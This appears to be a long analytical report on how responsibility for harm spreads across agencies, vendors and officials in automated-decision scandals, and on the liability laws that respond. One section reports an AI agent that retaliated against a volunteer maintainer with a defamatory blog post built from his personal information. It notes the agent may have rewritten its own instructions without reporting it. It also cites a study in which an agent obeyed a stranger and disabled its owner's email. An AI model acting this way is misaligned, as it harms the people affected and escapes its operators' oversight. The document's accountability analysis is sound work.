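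In three of the cases, the government had also cut back a check by its own staff. Robodebt dropped the compliance officer's search for better evidence, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, and Michigan laid off nearly all its fraud investigators. All three then treated a missing reply as evidence against the claimant. This left claimants to find the mistakes, although they had the least access to the records. The Dutch tax service and the Detroit police kept their human reviewers, but those reviewers caught little.

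Governments paid nearly all the compensation, with public money. No data source paid anything unless it was also the deployer. The Dutch tax service was both, and the regulator fined it for misusing data. No official or engineer is known to have been convicted of a crime in any of the cases.

This comparison is biased towards harm that could be at least partly traced, because journalists, auditors or lawyers exposed all six cases. Cases that nobody traced are missing, and they may include the worst examples of diffused responsibility.

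### How much difference one party could have made

Every party in the table can say in its defense that others were involved too. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a way to work out when that defense has any merit.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern start with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote counts as a cause under the usual test, because the candidate would still have won 10–1 if that voter had switched sides, yet the voters obviously brought about the result. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other votes would have to change before one voter's choice decided the election. The number is five, because at 6–5 any one of the winner's supporters could reverse the result.

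A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. Each voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the winner's supporters would have scored 1. A party that was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a caseworker, a supervisor and a lawyer all review a decision to cut off someone's benefit, and all three wrongly approve it. If one objection was enough to stop the decision, each of them could have prevented the harm alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the rules required two objections, each reviewer's objection would have made a difference only if one of the others had also objected, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

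| Objections needed to stop the decision | Each checker's score | Total for the three |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1½ |
| Three | 1/3 | 1 |

Each score measures how close one person was to being able to prevent the harm, not that person's share of a fixed total. The three scores add up to 1 only if all three people would have had to object to stop the decision. If one objection would have been enough, each of them scores 1, even if the agency adds a fourth checker who also approves. Other people's involvement lowers a party's score only where it means that party's objection alone would not have stopped the decision.

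The process that any one objection can stop is the safest of the three, because harm gets through only if everyone fails to object. It is also the one in which everyone who fails to object is fully responsible, which is awkward for anyone in a long chain of approvals.

Most of the Detroit approvals were of this kind. If the state police reviewer, the sergeant, the prosecutor or the magistrate had refused, Williams would probably not have been arrested on that evidence, so each scores 1.

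The measure also helps with the argument over Scott Morrison. If a question from him would have stopped Robodebt, as the Royal Commission's account suggests, his failure to ask scores 1. If officials would have reassured him, as the NACC thought, stopping the scheme would also have required a franker answer from one of them. That further change lowers his score to 1/2. So even if the NACC is right about what would have happened, his failure to ask still counts as a partial cause.

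The result depends on how one describes the case, though. Suppose that if the Detroit sergeant had refused to sign, the detective would have found another sergeant. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar puzzle, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Suzy scores 1/2 in a simple model of the event, 1 in a more detailed model that records whose rock hit the bottle, and 1/2 again if the detailed model rules out a miss by Billy. A replaceable person's score may therefore be lower, but it does not fall to zero, which agrees with Thompson's view that "somebody else would have done it" cannot excuse everyone.

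In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern admits that the definition is naive in other ways. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, both back the winner, and each can split their votes. The larger voter scores 1 and the smaller scores 1/2. The smaller would still score 1/2 if they had one vote and the larger had a thousand. One could give the parties different weights, but somebody would have to choose them. Without weights, a junior clerk and a minister who could each have stopped a decision get the same score.

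### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so the score does not determine moral blame. A separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a party did not know. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

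The difference between responsibility and blame matters in the Detroit case. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the state police reviewer, who saw only the two photographs, reasonably put the chance of a wrongful arrest at 10 per cent. Jennifer Coulson, the examiner, had seen that one algorithm missed Williams altogether, so suppose she should have put it at 60 per cent. Either woman could have stopped the lead, so both score 1 for responsibility, but the reviewer's degree of blame is 0.1 and Coulson's is 0.6.

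The degree of blame depends on whether a person is judged by what they believed or what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Judged by what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that the danger was in the medical literature and the doctor ought to have checked, in which case the blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs and does not determine which one a court should use. If the Detroit reviewer ought to have asked for the lists of candidates, her blame rises to 0.6 as well.

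HMRC and the Home Office can be distinguished in the same way. HMRC could have prevented the wrongful suspensions by keeping the payroll check in place, and the Home Office could have prevented them by withholding its matches, so each scores 1 for responsibility. HMRC is more to blame because it knew it had moved the check.

### Why nobody pays for the check

People hold others responsible partly to make them careful next time. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) explains why this works badly when the people held responsible share the consequences. In the model, each member of a team chooses how much effort to make. Nobody can observe an individual's effort, only what the team produces, which the members divide among themselves.

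For example, a tax office, a vendor and a benefits agency might each bear a third of the cost of any wrongful decisions. A check costing 40 would avert an expected harm of 100, for an overall gain of 60, but whichever party paid for it would save itself only about 33. Each does better by not paying, so nobody checks and the risk remains. If only two parties split the cost of the harm equally, either would gain by paying 40 to save itself 50, although each might still wait for the other to pay.

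If the agency bore the whole loss, it would pay 40 to avoid losing 100, but the tax office and the vendor would have no reason to be careful.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) sets out the proof that no rule for dividing the team's output solves this problem. At the best level of effort, the burden on a member of working slightly harder equals the value of the extra output. To keep members at that level, the rule must make anyone who slacks lose the full value of the output the team loses. Because nobody knows who slacked, the rule must deduct that full amount from every member. With three members, the deductions total three times the loss, but the output to be divided has fallen only by the loss itself.

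Let sᵢ(x) be member i's share of an output x. If the sharing rule is smooth, good incentives require each share to rise by one dollar with every extra dollar of output, so sᵢ′ = 1 for all three members. But the shares must add up to x, so s₁′ + s₂′ + s₃′ = 1, and no smooth rule can meet both conditions. Border's full proof also covers rules with sudden jumps.

The solution is to drop the requirement that the sums balance. In the example, each of the three parties might owe the full 100 if the harm occurs, 300 in total, with the excess going to somebody outside the team. Holmstrom regarded administering such a scheme as a new role for a principal, the person or body that the team works for. A weakness of the scheme is that everyone suffers for one member's failure. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that it gets the best effort from people who are indifferent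 to risk, but not generally from people who dislike risk.

The parties in the government cases had even less reason to check than those in the example. The Australian Taxation Office and the Home Office paid none of the compensation, rather than the third assumed in the example, so they had no financial reason to pay for a check, however little it cost. Where the deployer did pay, it used public money, so the officials who had left out the check lost none of their own.

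### Making the careless party pay for everything

Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can see who made an effort, but a court can often find out who carried out a check. Under a negligence rule, a party owes damages only if it took less than reasonable care.

Suppose a court would expect the benefits agency to make the check that costs 40. If the agency skips it, only the agency is negligent. Under joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible, the agency owes the full 100, so it makes the check. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, compare this with a rule under which each party owes only its own share. The agency would then owe 33, and the claimant could not recover the rest because the tax office and the vendor had done nothing wrong. The agency would again save money by skipping the check.

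The rule can also work when several parties have to be careful. Suppose that a vendor and an agency must each make a check costing 40 to avert the harm of 100. If both skip it, at least one of them owes 50 or more, however the court divides the 100, and would rather spend 40 on the check. The other is then the only careless party and owes the full 100, so it checks too. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, proves a general version of this, building on work by Landes and Posner. If the court sets the right standard of care and can see what everyone did, any division of the damages between careless parties gives them enough reason to take care.

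Joint and several liability also makes a claim more valuable. Kornhauser and Revesz imagine a plaintiff who claims $100 from two equally at-fault defendants, with an independent 50 per cent chance of winning against each. If each defendant owes only half, the plaintiff receives $50 on average. If either can be made to pay the full amount, the plaintiff receives $100 unless both defendants win, which happens one time in four, so the average is $75.

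These conclusions do not hold under all conditions. Under strict liability, even careful parties bear part of the cost of another party's carelessness, as in Holmstrom's model of teams. Kornhauser and Revesz show that joint and several liability does not solve this problem.

Bankruptcy also complicates liability. A vendor with no assets has nothing to lose from a lawsuit, which leaves its solvent partner liable for all the damages. This can make the partner more careful. But if the damages are more than the partner could ever pay, it may act as though it had no assets either, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. If the partner were liable only for its own share, it would still have assets to protect. They conclude that neither full liability nor liability limited to a party's own share is always better.

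Courts also make mistakes about who was careful. In the MiDAS litigation, witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's staff had helped word the forms. Golding finds that when the parties know more than the court does, how damages are divided starts to matter. It can then be more efficient to let a defendant who has paid recover part of the money from the others.

There is also some evidence against joint and several liability. Most American states have reformed the rule, and Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell as states did so. This is consistent with potential wrongdoers taking more care after the reforms. Accidental deaths are very different from benefit decisions, and the reforms may not have caused the fall. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that the rule always makes people more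 careful.

### Whether delegation protects those at the top

Politicians may have a reason to spread responsibility on purpose if voters blame them less when somebody else runs the service. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 1,000 people in England. Participants looked at photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary place called Normaltown. Each of four groups of 250 then read a different description of how the local government managed repairs, and participants rated how far its politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

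| Who managed the repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private company under contract | 77.9 |

Participants assigned 5.2 points more blame to politicians who managed the repairs themselves than to politicians they had no information about (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 8.8). Politicians who handed the work to an internal unit received 4.2 points less blame than those who managed it themselves (0.5 to 7.8). Those who contracted it out received only 2.7 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

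James and colleagues concluded that politicians can shift blame to their own managers but not to a contractor. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The two groups differ by only 1.5 points, and James and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the two reductions are not significantly different. The effects are also small, and average blame was above 75 regardless of what participants had read.

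Later experiments mostly found that people blame government somewhat less when a contractor provides the service. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, repeated the study with 3,600 people in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time contracting out did reduce blame, though typically by less in East Asia. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, surveyed more than 1,500 Americans, who blamed public officials less when a partnership with a private company had delivered the failed service. The University of Kansas' *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants read about a death during prisoner transport and blamed the government significantly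 less if a contractor was in charge.

Longer contracting chains do not clearly protect politicians from blame more than short ones. Marvel and Girth (2015), in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, varied the type of provider and the number of links between it and the politicians, and found only mixed support for either affecting blame. Contracting also has a political downside. *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government* found that people were more likely to blame local government for a contractor's failures than to praise it for a contractor's successes.

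The results for algorithms are less consistent. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, 1,098 Chinese participants blamed the government less for errors that involved AI than for errors by officials alone. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. But they held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had supplied it.

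Studies of individual decision-makers also disagree. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran two experiments on three American samples and found that blame did not shift from judges to the algorithms advising them. *The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it*, which covered courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, found that advice from an AI system made a biased decision-maker seem less responsible, by about as much as advice from a human. Sharing the decision may therefore matter more than whether it is shared with software or a person. The Dutch result fits this, since buying an algorithm from a vendor is a kind of contracting out.

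All these participants judged imaginary failures, usually after reading a short description. In a real scandal, opposition parties and journalists spend months telling voters who was in charge. Any similar small reduction in blame was not enough to keep the Dutch cabinet in office.

Leaders seem to get more protection from the bodies that formally judge them. The NACC accepted Morrison's reliance on his officials, and the appeals court in the MiDAS case would not hold two senior officials responsible for undelivered letters. Leaders who delegate work know less about it, so a forum that asks only what they actually knew will find less to blame in those who delegated most. Asking what they should have known, as the lawyer in Chockler and Halpern's example does, removes much of that advantage.

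## An AI agent that attacked a volunteer programmer: finding who was answerable

The victims in all six government cases could name the organisation that had acted against them, but Scott Shambaugh could not name who was behind the AI agent that published an article attacking him in February 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or using software, with little human direction. This one ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. Its operator, the person who had set it up, came forward anonymously after six days.

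### The rejected code

Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor AI-generated code, so they required every contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood the changes.

An account in the name of MJ Rathbun then offered a small change to make the library faster. The change answered a request labelled "Good first issue", which Shambaugh had set aside for beginners to learn from. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing at the time, thought the change was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected the agent's code under the project's policy.

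The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it from the discussion of the code. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past work and personal information for material. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and of protecting "his little fiefdom" out of insecurity, and it presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

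About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and could put pressure on the publication. Readers of the agent's article did not know who was responsible for it.

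### What the operator admitted

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, and to blog about its work so that they could follow its progress without receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

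OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. Three parties may have contributed to the file in this case. OpenClaw supplies a default version, the operator can edit it, and the agent can rewrite it while running. The version the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with one not to be "an asshole". The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The file also included an instruction to report any changes the agent made to it, so if the agent wrote those lines, either it failed to report them or the operator missed the report.

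Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had written it while posing as an agent. The agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. Nobody could have steered the agent throughout, but the operator could have sent it a message at any time. The spelling mistakes in some of the boldest lines of the personality file suggest that a person wrote at least part of it.

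The best evidence is probably gone. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The operator stopped the agent and deleted the machines it ran on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*. Those machines may have held the operator's messages and earlier versions of the personality file, which could have shown who wrote the combative lines and whether anyone ordered the attack.

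The missing evidence affects how much blame the operator deserves, but it does not clear them. If they ordered the attack, they harmed Shambaugh deliberately. If they did not, they had still given a program a public platform and told it not to consult them, and they had either written its combative instructions or failed to notice them. Under Thompson's test, negligent ignorance of this kind does not excuse the operator.

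Coming forward also did not make the operator accountable in Bovens's sense. The operator explained their conduct in public, but people who did not know the operator's name could impose few consequences. The operator could also choose which questions to answer, and did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

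### What each party could have done

Several other parties had made the agent possible, though none of them knew as much about it as the operator.

| Party | What it controlled | What others could have asked it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's accounts, instructions and machine | Read posts before publication, stop the agent after the attack and give a name |
| OpenClaw's author and contributors | The program's default settings and personality file | Make agents ask before publishing, and keep a record that agents cannot alter |
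| Makers of add-ons | Extra functions that operators can install | Fix security flaws |
| Model developers | How their AI models respond, and access to models on their own servers | Train models to refuse personal attacks, and investigate complaints |
| GitHub and other hosting sites | Accounts, web pages and sign-up records | Suspend the account, preserve the records and give them to a court if ordered |

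The operator had the most control and could have single-handedly prevented the attack by reviewing what the agent published. That gives them a responsibility score of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale.

A model developer is a company that trains the AI model an agent runs on. Shambaugh's posts do not identify the model that wrote the attack, and the operator had been switching between models from several companies. If the agent would have used another model after one refused, preventing the attack would have taken at least two refusals, and the developer whose model wrote it would score no more than 1/2. The switching also meant that no company saw everything the agent was doing. This created an accountability horizon, whether or not the operator intended it.

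OpenClaw's author, Peter Steinberger, had less control over this agent. The program's licence allows anyone to use and change it, and disclaims liability. This resembles Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability, except that Steinberger has also given up control of the copies. More than 140,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project when ADM+S, an Australian research centre, wrote about it. Nobody can switch off all the copies from one place, but Steinberger and the contributors could still change the default settings in new releases. The default personality file included the words "You're becoming someone" and an invitation for agents to update the file.

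The makers of add-ons are the least likely to be at fault. More than a quarter of OpenClaw's community add-ons contain security flaws, but nothing in Shambaugh's account suggests that any of them contributed to the attack.

Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that AI companies, programs such as OpenClaw and operators all need safeguards. But an operator who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the safeguards from both the model and the program. The only remaining safeguards are then the operator's own restraint and whatever rules the hosting sites enforce.

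### When someone else gives the order

As far as anyone knows, no outsider told the agent to attack Shambaugh. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent obeys someone other than its owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In one case, an agent disabled its owner's email at another person's request, without the owner's knowledge.

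Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, or the owner who had not restricted access. They also consider the program's developers, who gave the agent wide powers, and the company whose model was open to this kind of persuasion. They leave the question unanswered, noting that psychology, philosophy and law approach it differently. Psychologists study whom people blame, philosophers ask whom they should blame, and courts decide who faces the consequences.

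The owner in that experiment was also the victim, and so has a better excuse than the operator in Shambaugh's case. But that excuse is weaker if the owner knew the agent obeyed strangers and still left it open to their instructions. Doing so is careless in much the same way as telling an agent not to ask before replying.

Shapira and colleagues found that people often treat the owner as responsible, although the agents did not reliably behave as if they answered to their owners. The researchers want builders and deployers to state, at a minimum, what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures it will not catch. Such a statement would give the injured person something to check, and for the agent that attacked Shambaugh it would have shown that there was very little oversight.

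### Seventeen conditions out of twenty

*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try, and uses OpenClaw as its example. Its researchers reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven worked in law and seven studied or worked on the social side of AI. The researchers derived 20 conditions that undermine accountability from this material and turned each into a question.

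They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, the project has hundreds of contributors but no designated person who answers for harm. The agent can change its own instructions, and it published the attack too quickly for a person to intervene. The three conditions they did not detect were excessive trust in the machine's judgement, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and pressure to put profit first. They note that these might still be present, since they used only three public sources.

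The count of seventeen of the twenty conditions is a poor measure of how unaccountable OpenClaw is. At least three of the conditions would apply to any current AI system, however well a company ran it: the system is not a legal person, is not a natural person and cannot experience consequences. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the most autonomous agent system with public documentation, which may have raised the count.

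Some individual findings are also doubtful. The researchers concluded that people could not clearly tell the agent from a human, because it used a human-sounding identity on several sites. But Shambaugh told Weiss that the agent's website had identified it as an agent, and he had recognised it as one before the attack. The researchers also cited the absence of legal action as evidence that the responsible actor lacked legal personhood. The agent does lack it, but its operator is a person who could be sued.

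### Whether accountability was impossible

In the philosophical argument behind the framework, the researchers compare being accountable to being a company director. Even a capable person is not a director until a company appoints them under rules that create the position. Similarly, accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone whom institutions recognise as able to answer. If an arrangement contains no such person, the researchers argue that someone has to change the arrangement, because trying harder within it cannot produce accountability.

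They place the conditions on a scale by how much would have to change to remove them. An organisation where nobody is in charge can often fix that with existing measures, by naming a responsible person. Other conditions require new laws or different financial incentives, which are possible, but people who benefit from the current system may resist them. No reform can remove the conditions at the far end of the scale, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. In those cases, the law can only make a human liable, regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

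For most of the scale, then, "impossible" means impossible until somebody changes the rules. That is a useful warning against just asking people to behave better, but a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. The strict version applies to holding the AI itself accountable, whereas Shambaugh needed the agent's operator to answer for what it did, whether or not the agent could feel remorse. One of the paper's interviewees compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner.

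This owner was hard to find, but subpoenas might have revealed who it was. Shambaugh told Weiss that it would take one subpoena to get an email address from GitHub and another to get information from Google. He had also found clues to the owner's location and background but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt.

A subpoena would also have required a legal case. Shambaugh had called the post defamatory in February, but by March he thought its false statements were not damaging enough to be libellous. The operator therefore stayed anonymous partly because Shambaugh chose not to pursue them and partly because he doubted that the post was unlawful, and neither reason shows that accountability was impossible.

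The claim would be stronger for an agent that no human controlled. If someone abandoned an agent and it kept itself running on other people's computers without their knowledge, there might be no operator left to stop it. A court could still look for the person who released it, but that person might no longer be able to control it.

### What registration and logs would have changed

If the main obstacle is finding the operator, registering agents is more practical than debating responsibility philosophically. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an identifier that works like a car's number plate, linking an agent to a responsible person without revealing that person's name to everyone the agent deals with. If the agent caused harm, a registry could release the name through a legal process. A US Senate bill would also promote standards for checking agents' identity and actions, according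 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

With such a system, Shambaugh could have taken his complaint to the registry without first working out which companies held useful records. A log kept outside the operator's control would have survived the deletion of the agent's machines. If it recorded changes to the personality file and the operator's messages, it could have resolved most of the uncertainty in Shambaugh's estimates of 75, 20 and 5 per cent. A record of the models in use would have shown which developer to question. *No One to Blame* gives this view some support, since it calls the attack untraceable partly because the operator had not registered the agent.

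Finding the responsible party can take days even when it is a large company. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported an intrusion, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were the source (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

The operators most likely to cause trouble have the most reason to avoid registration. OpenClaw runs on private computers, so nobody has to approve an agent before it starts. The proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would also let websites ignore an agent's identity. GitHub could require registration, but it would then have to detect unregistered agents whose accounts looked like those of human programmers. Hadfield and colleagues accept that malicious operators could cover their tracks and that an AI without a human behind it might evade detection.

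Registration is therefore more likely to catch careless operators than determined attackers. That would still be useful, because Shambaugh considers carelessness the most likely explanation for what happened to him. But identifying the operator would not have settled whether they owed him anything for an article they said they had not ordered or read. In the government cases, people knew which agencies were involved and still struggled to establish who was liable.

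## Laws that assign responsibility along the chain

Even when everyone behind a harmful decision is known, the law must still determine which of them pays for it. Legislators and courts have tried four approaches: forbidding people to blame the AI system they used, treating a supplier's output as the decision itself, setting each party's duties in advance, and letting the victim recover the whole loss from any manufacturer involved. How well each works depends on the harm. A false benefit debt is a financial loss imposed by an agency the victim can identify, whereas an AI agent may injure a stranger who has never dealt with its operator.

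### Taking away the excuse that the AI did it

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Few defendants had argued that an AI system was itself responsible for the harm it caused. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which this argument had succeeded. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

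AB 316 removes a defense but does not create new liability. Claimants must still prove every part of their case, and defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude such evidence. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, *AB 316*, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that the evidence is allowed.

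The amendment still lets parties blame each other. Suppose a benefits agency in California bills a woman for $5,000 that she does not owe because a vendor's AI system misread her wage records. Neither the agency nor the vendor can say that the AI acted alone. But the agency can blame the vendor's programming, the vendor can blame the agency's instructions, and both can blame the employer who filed the records. Michigan's vendors defended themselves in much this way, without needing to argue that a machine had acted independently.

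The law may not cover simpler benefit systems, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. Robodebt's central step was to divide a year's pay by 26, a rule that people had written in full.

AB 316 would matter more in a case like Scott Shambaugh's. In a Californian lawsuit, the operator of the agent that attacked him could not argue in defence that the agent acted on its own. The operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a personal attack, but the combative instructions they ran the agent with would weaken that argument.

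British regulators have reached a similar position by applying existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) consists of the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual users.

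In March, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do in the same way as for what their employees do, even if another company designed or supplied the agent (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the customer can therefore hold the shop to account without investigating its supplier. The shop could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to such products.

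This rule does not help someone with a false benefit debt, because consumer law covers businesses' dealings with their customers. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, notes in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) that the regulators wrote with consumers in mind. Loosemore knows of no published government position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, such as by claiming benefits or filling in official forms. Consumer law would not clearly have helped Shambaugh either, who was not the operator's customer.

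One advantage of holding the deployer responsible is that victims usually know who the deployer is. But the deployer may be unable to prevent the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the British parliament, found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it.

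One approach is to have the deployer compensate the victim and then recover money from its supplier. Whether it can recover anything depends on their contract, and Cobbe and colleagues found that large providers write contracts that leave legal responsibility with their customers.

Even regulators who insist that existing law applies expect it to be difficult to use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* quotes a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the DRCF's members, which warned that the regulator might be unable to identify a party responsible for the results of AI decisions. The paper also points out that a person's legal responsibility for a human agent's actions or a machine's failure depends on whether they could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took.

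### When a supplier's score is the decision

A company that supplies a score or ranking usually responds to complaints by saying its customer made the decision. Courts have limited this defence in two prominent cases.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said the bank had made the decision. A German court referred her case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

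The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, the article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), no one disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The question was whether a score counts as a decision if a bank employee then refuses the loan.

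The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also wanted to prevent a situation in which the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

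Suppose a vendor gives every benefits claimant a fraud score and an agency demands repayment from everyone who scores above 80. Under Article 22, the vendor has then made the decision, even if a caseworker signs each letter. If caseworkers investigate the high scorers and drop half the cases, the agency is relying on the score much less, and the ruling may not apply. The Dutch tax service's risk model probably belongs with the second example, because it selected claims for officials to examine. The discrimination in that model would still have been unlawful under other rules.

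The ruling also has little effect on a data source that supplies facts instead of scores. The Australian Taxation Office sent Human Services annual income totals, and Human Services used them to calculate debts. A department that sends a conclusion, as the Home Office did when it told HMRC who appeared to have left Britain, looks more like SCHUFA. But Article 22 also allows a government to authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards, which a private credit agency cannot do on its own.

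The ruling could apply to a company when another company's AI agent consults its service. For example, if a shop's agent refuses all customers whom an outside service rates as likely fraudsters, and the refusal affects those customers seriously enough, the service may have to justify its ratings.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's software, which helps employers screen applicants, rejected people on grounds such as race, age and disability. The statutes they rely on mainly regulate employers, and Workday was not the prospective employer.

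To get around this, the applicants argued that Workday was either an employment agency or its customers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts for another. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the first argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. The court accepted that Workday could be an agent, since employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, such an agent counts as an "employer" under the federal discrimination laws.

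A ruling on 22 June 2026 went further under Californian law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. She held that a business that carries out regulated hiring work for an employer is directly liable for its own part in it. She also allowed the Californian claims to continue for applicants outside the state, because the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its headquarters in California. She struck out a new theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the applicants did not have permission to add it.

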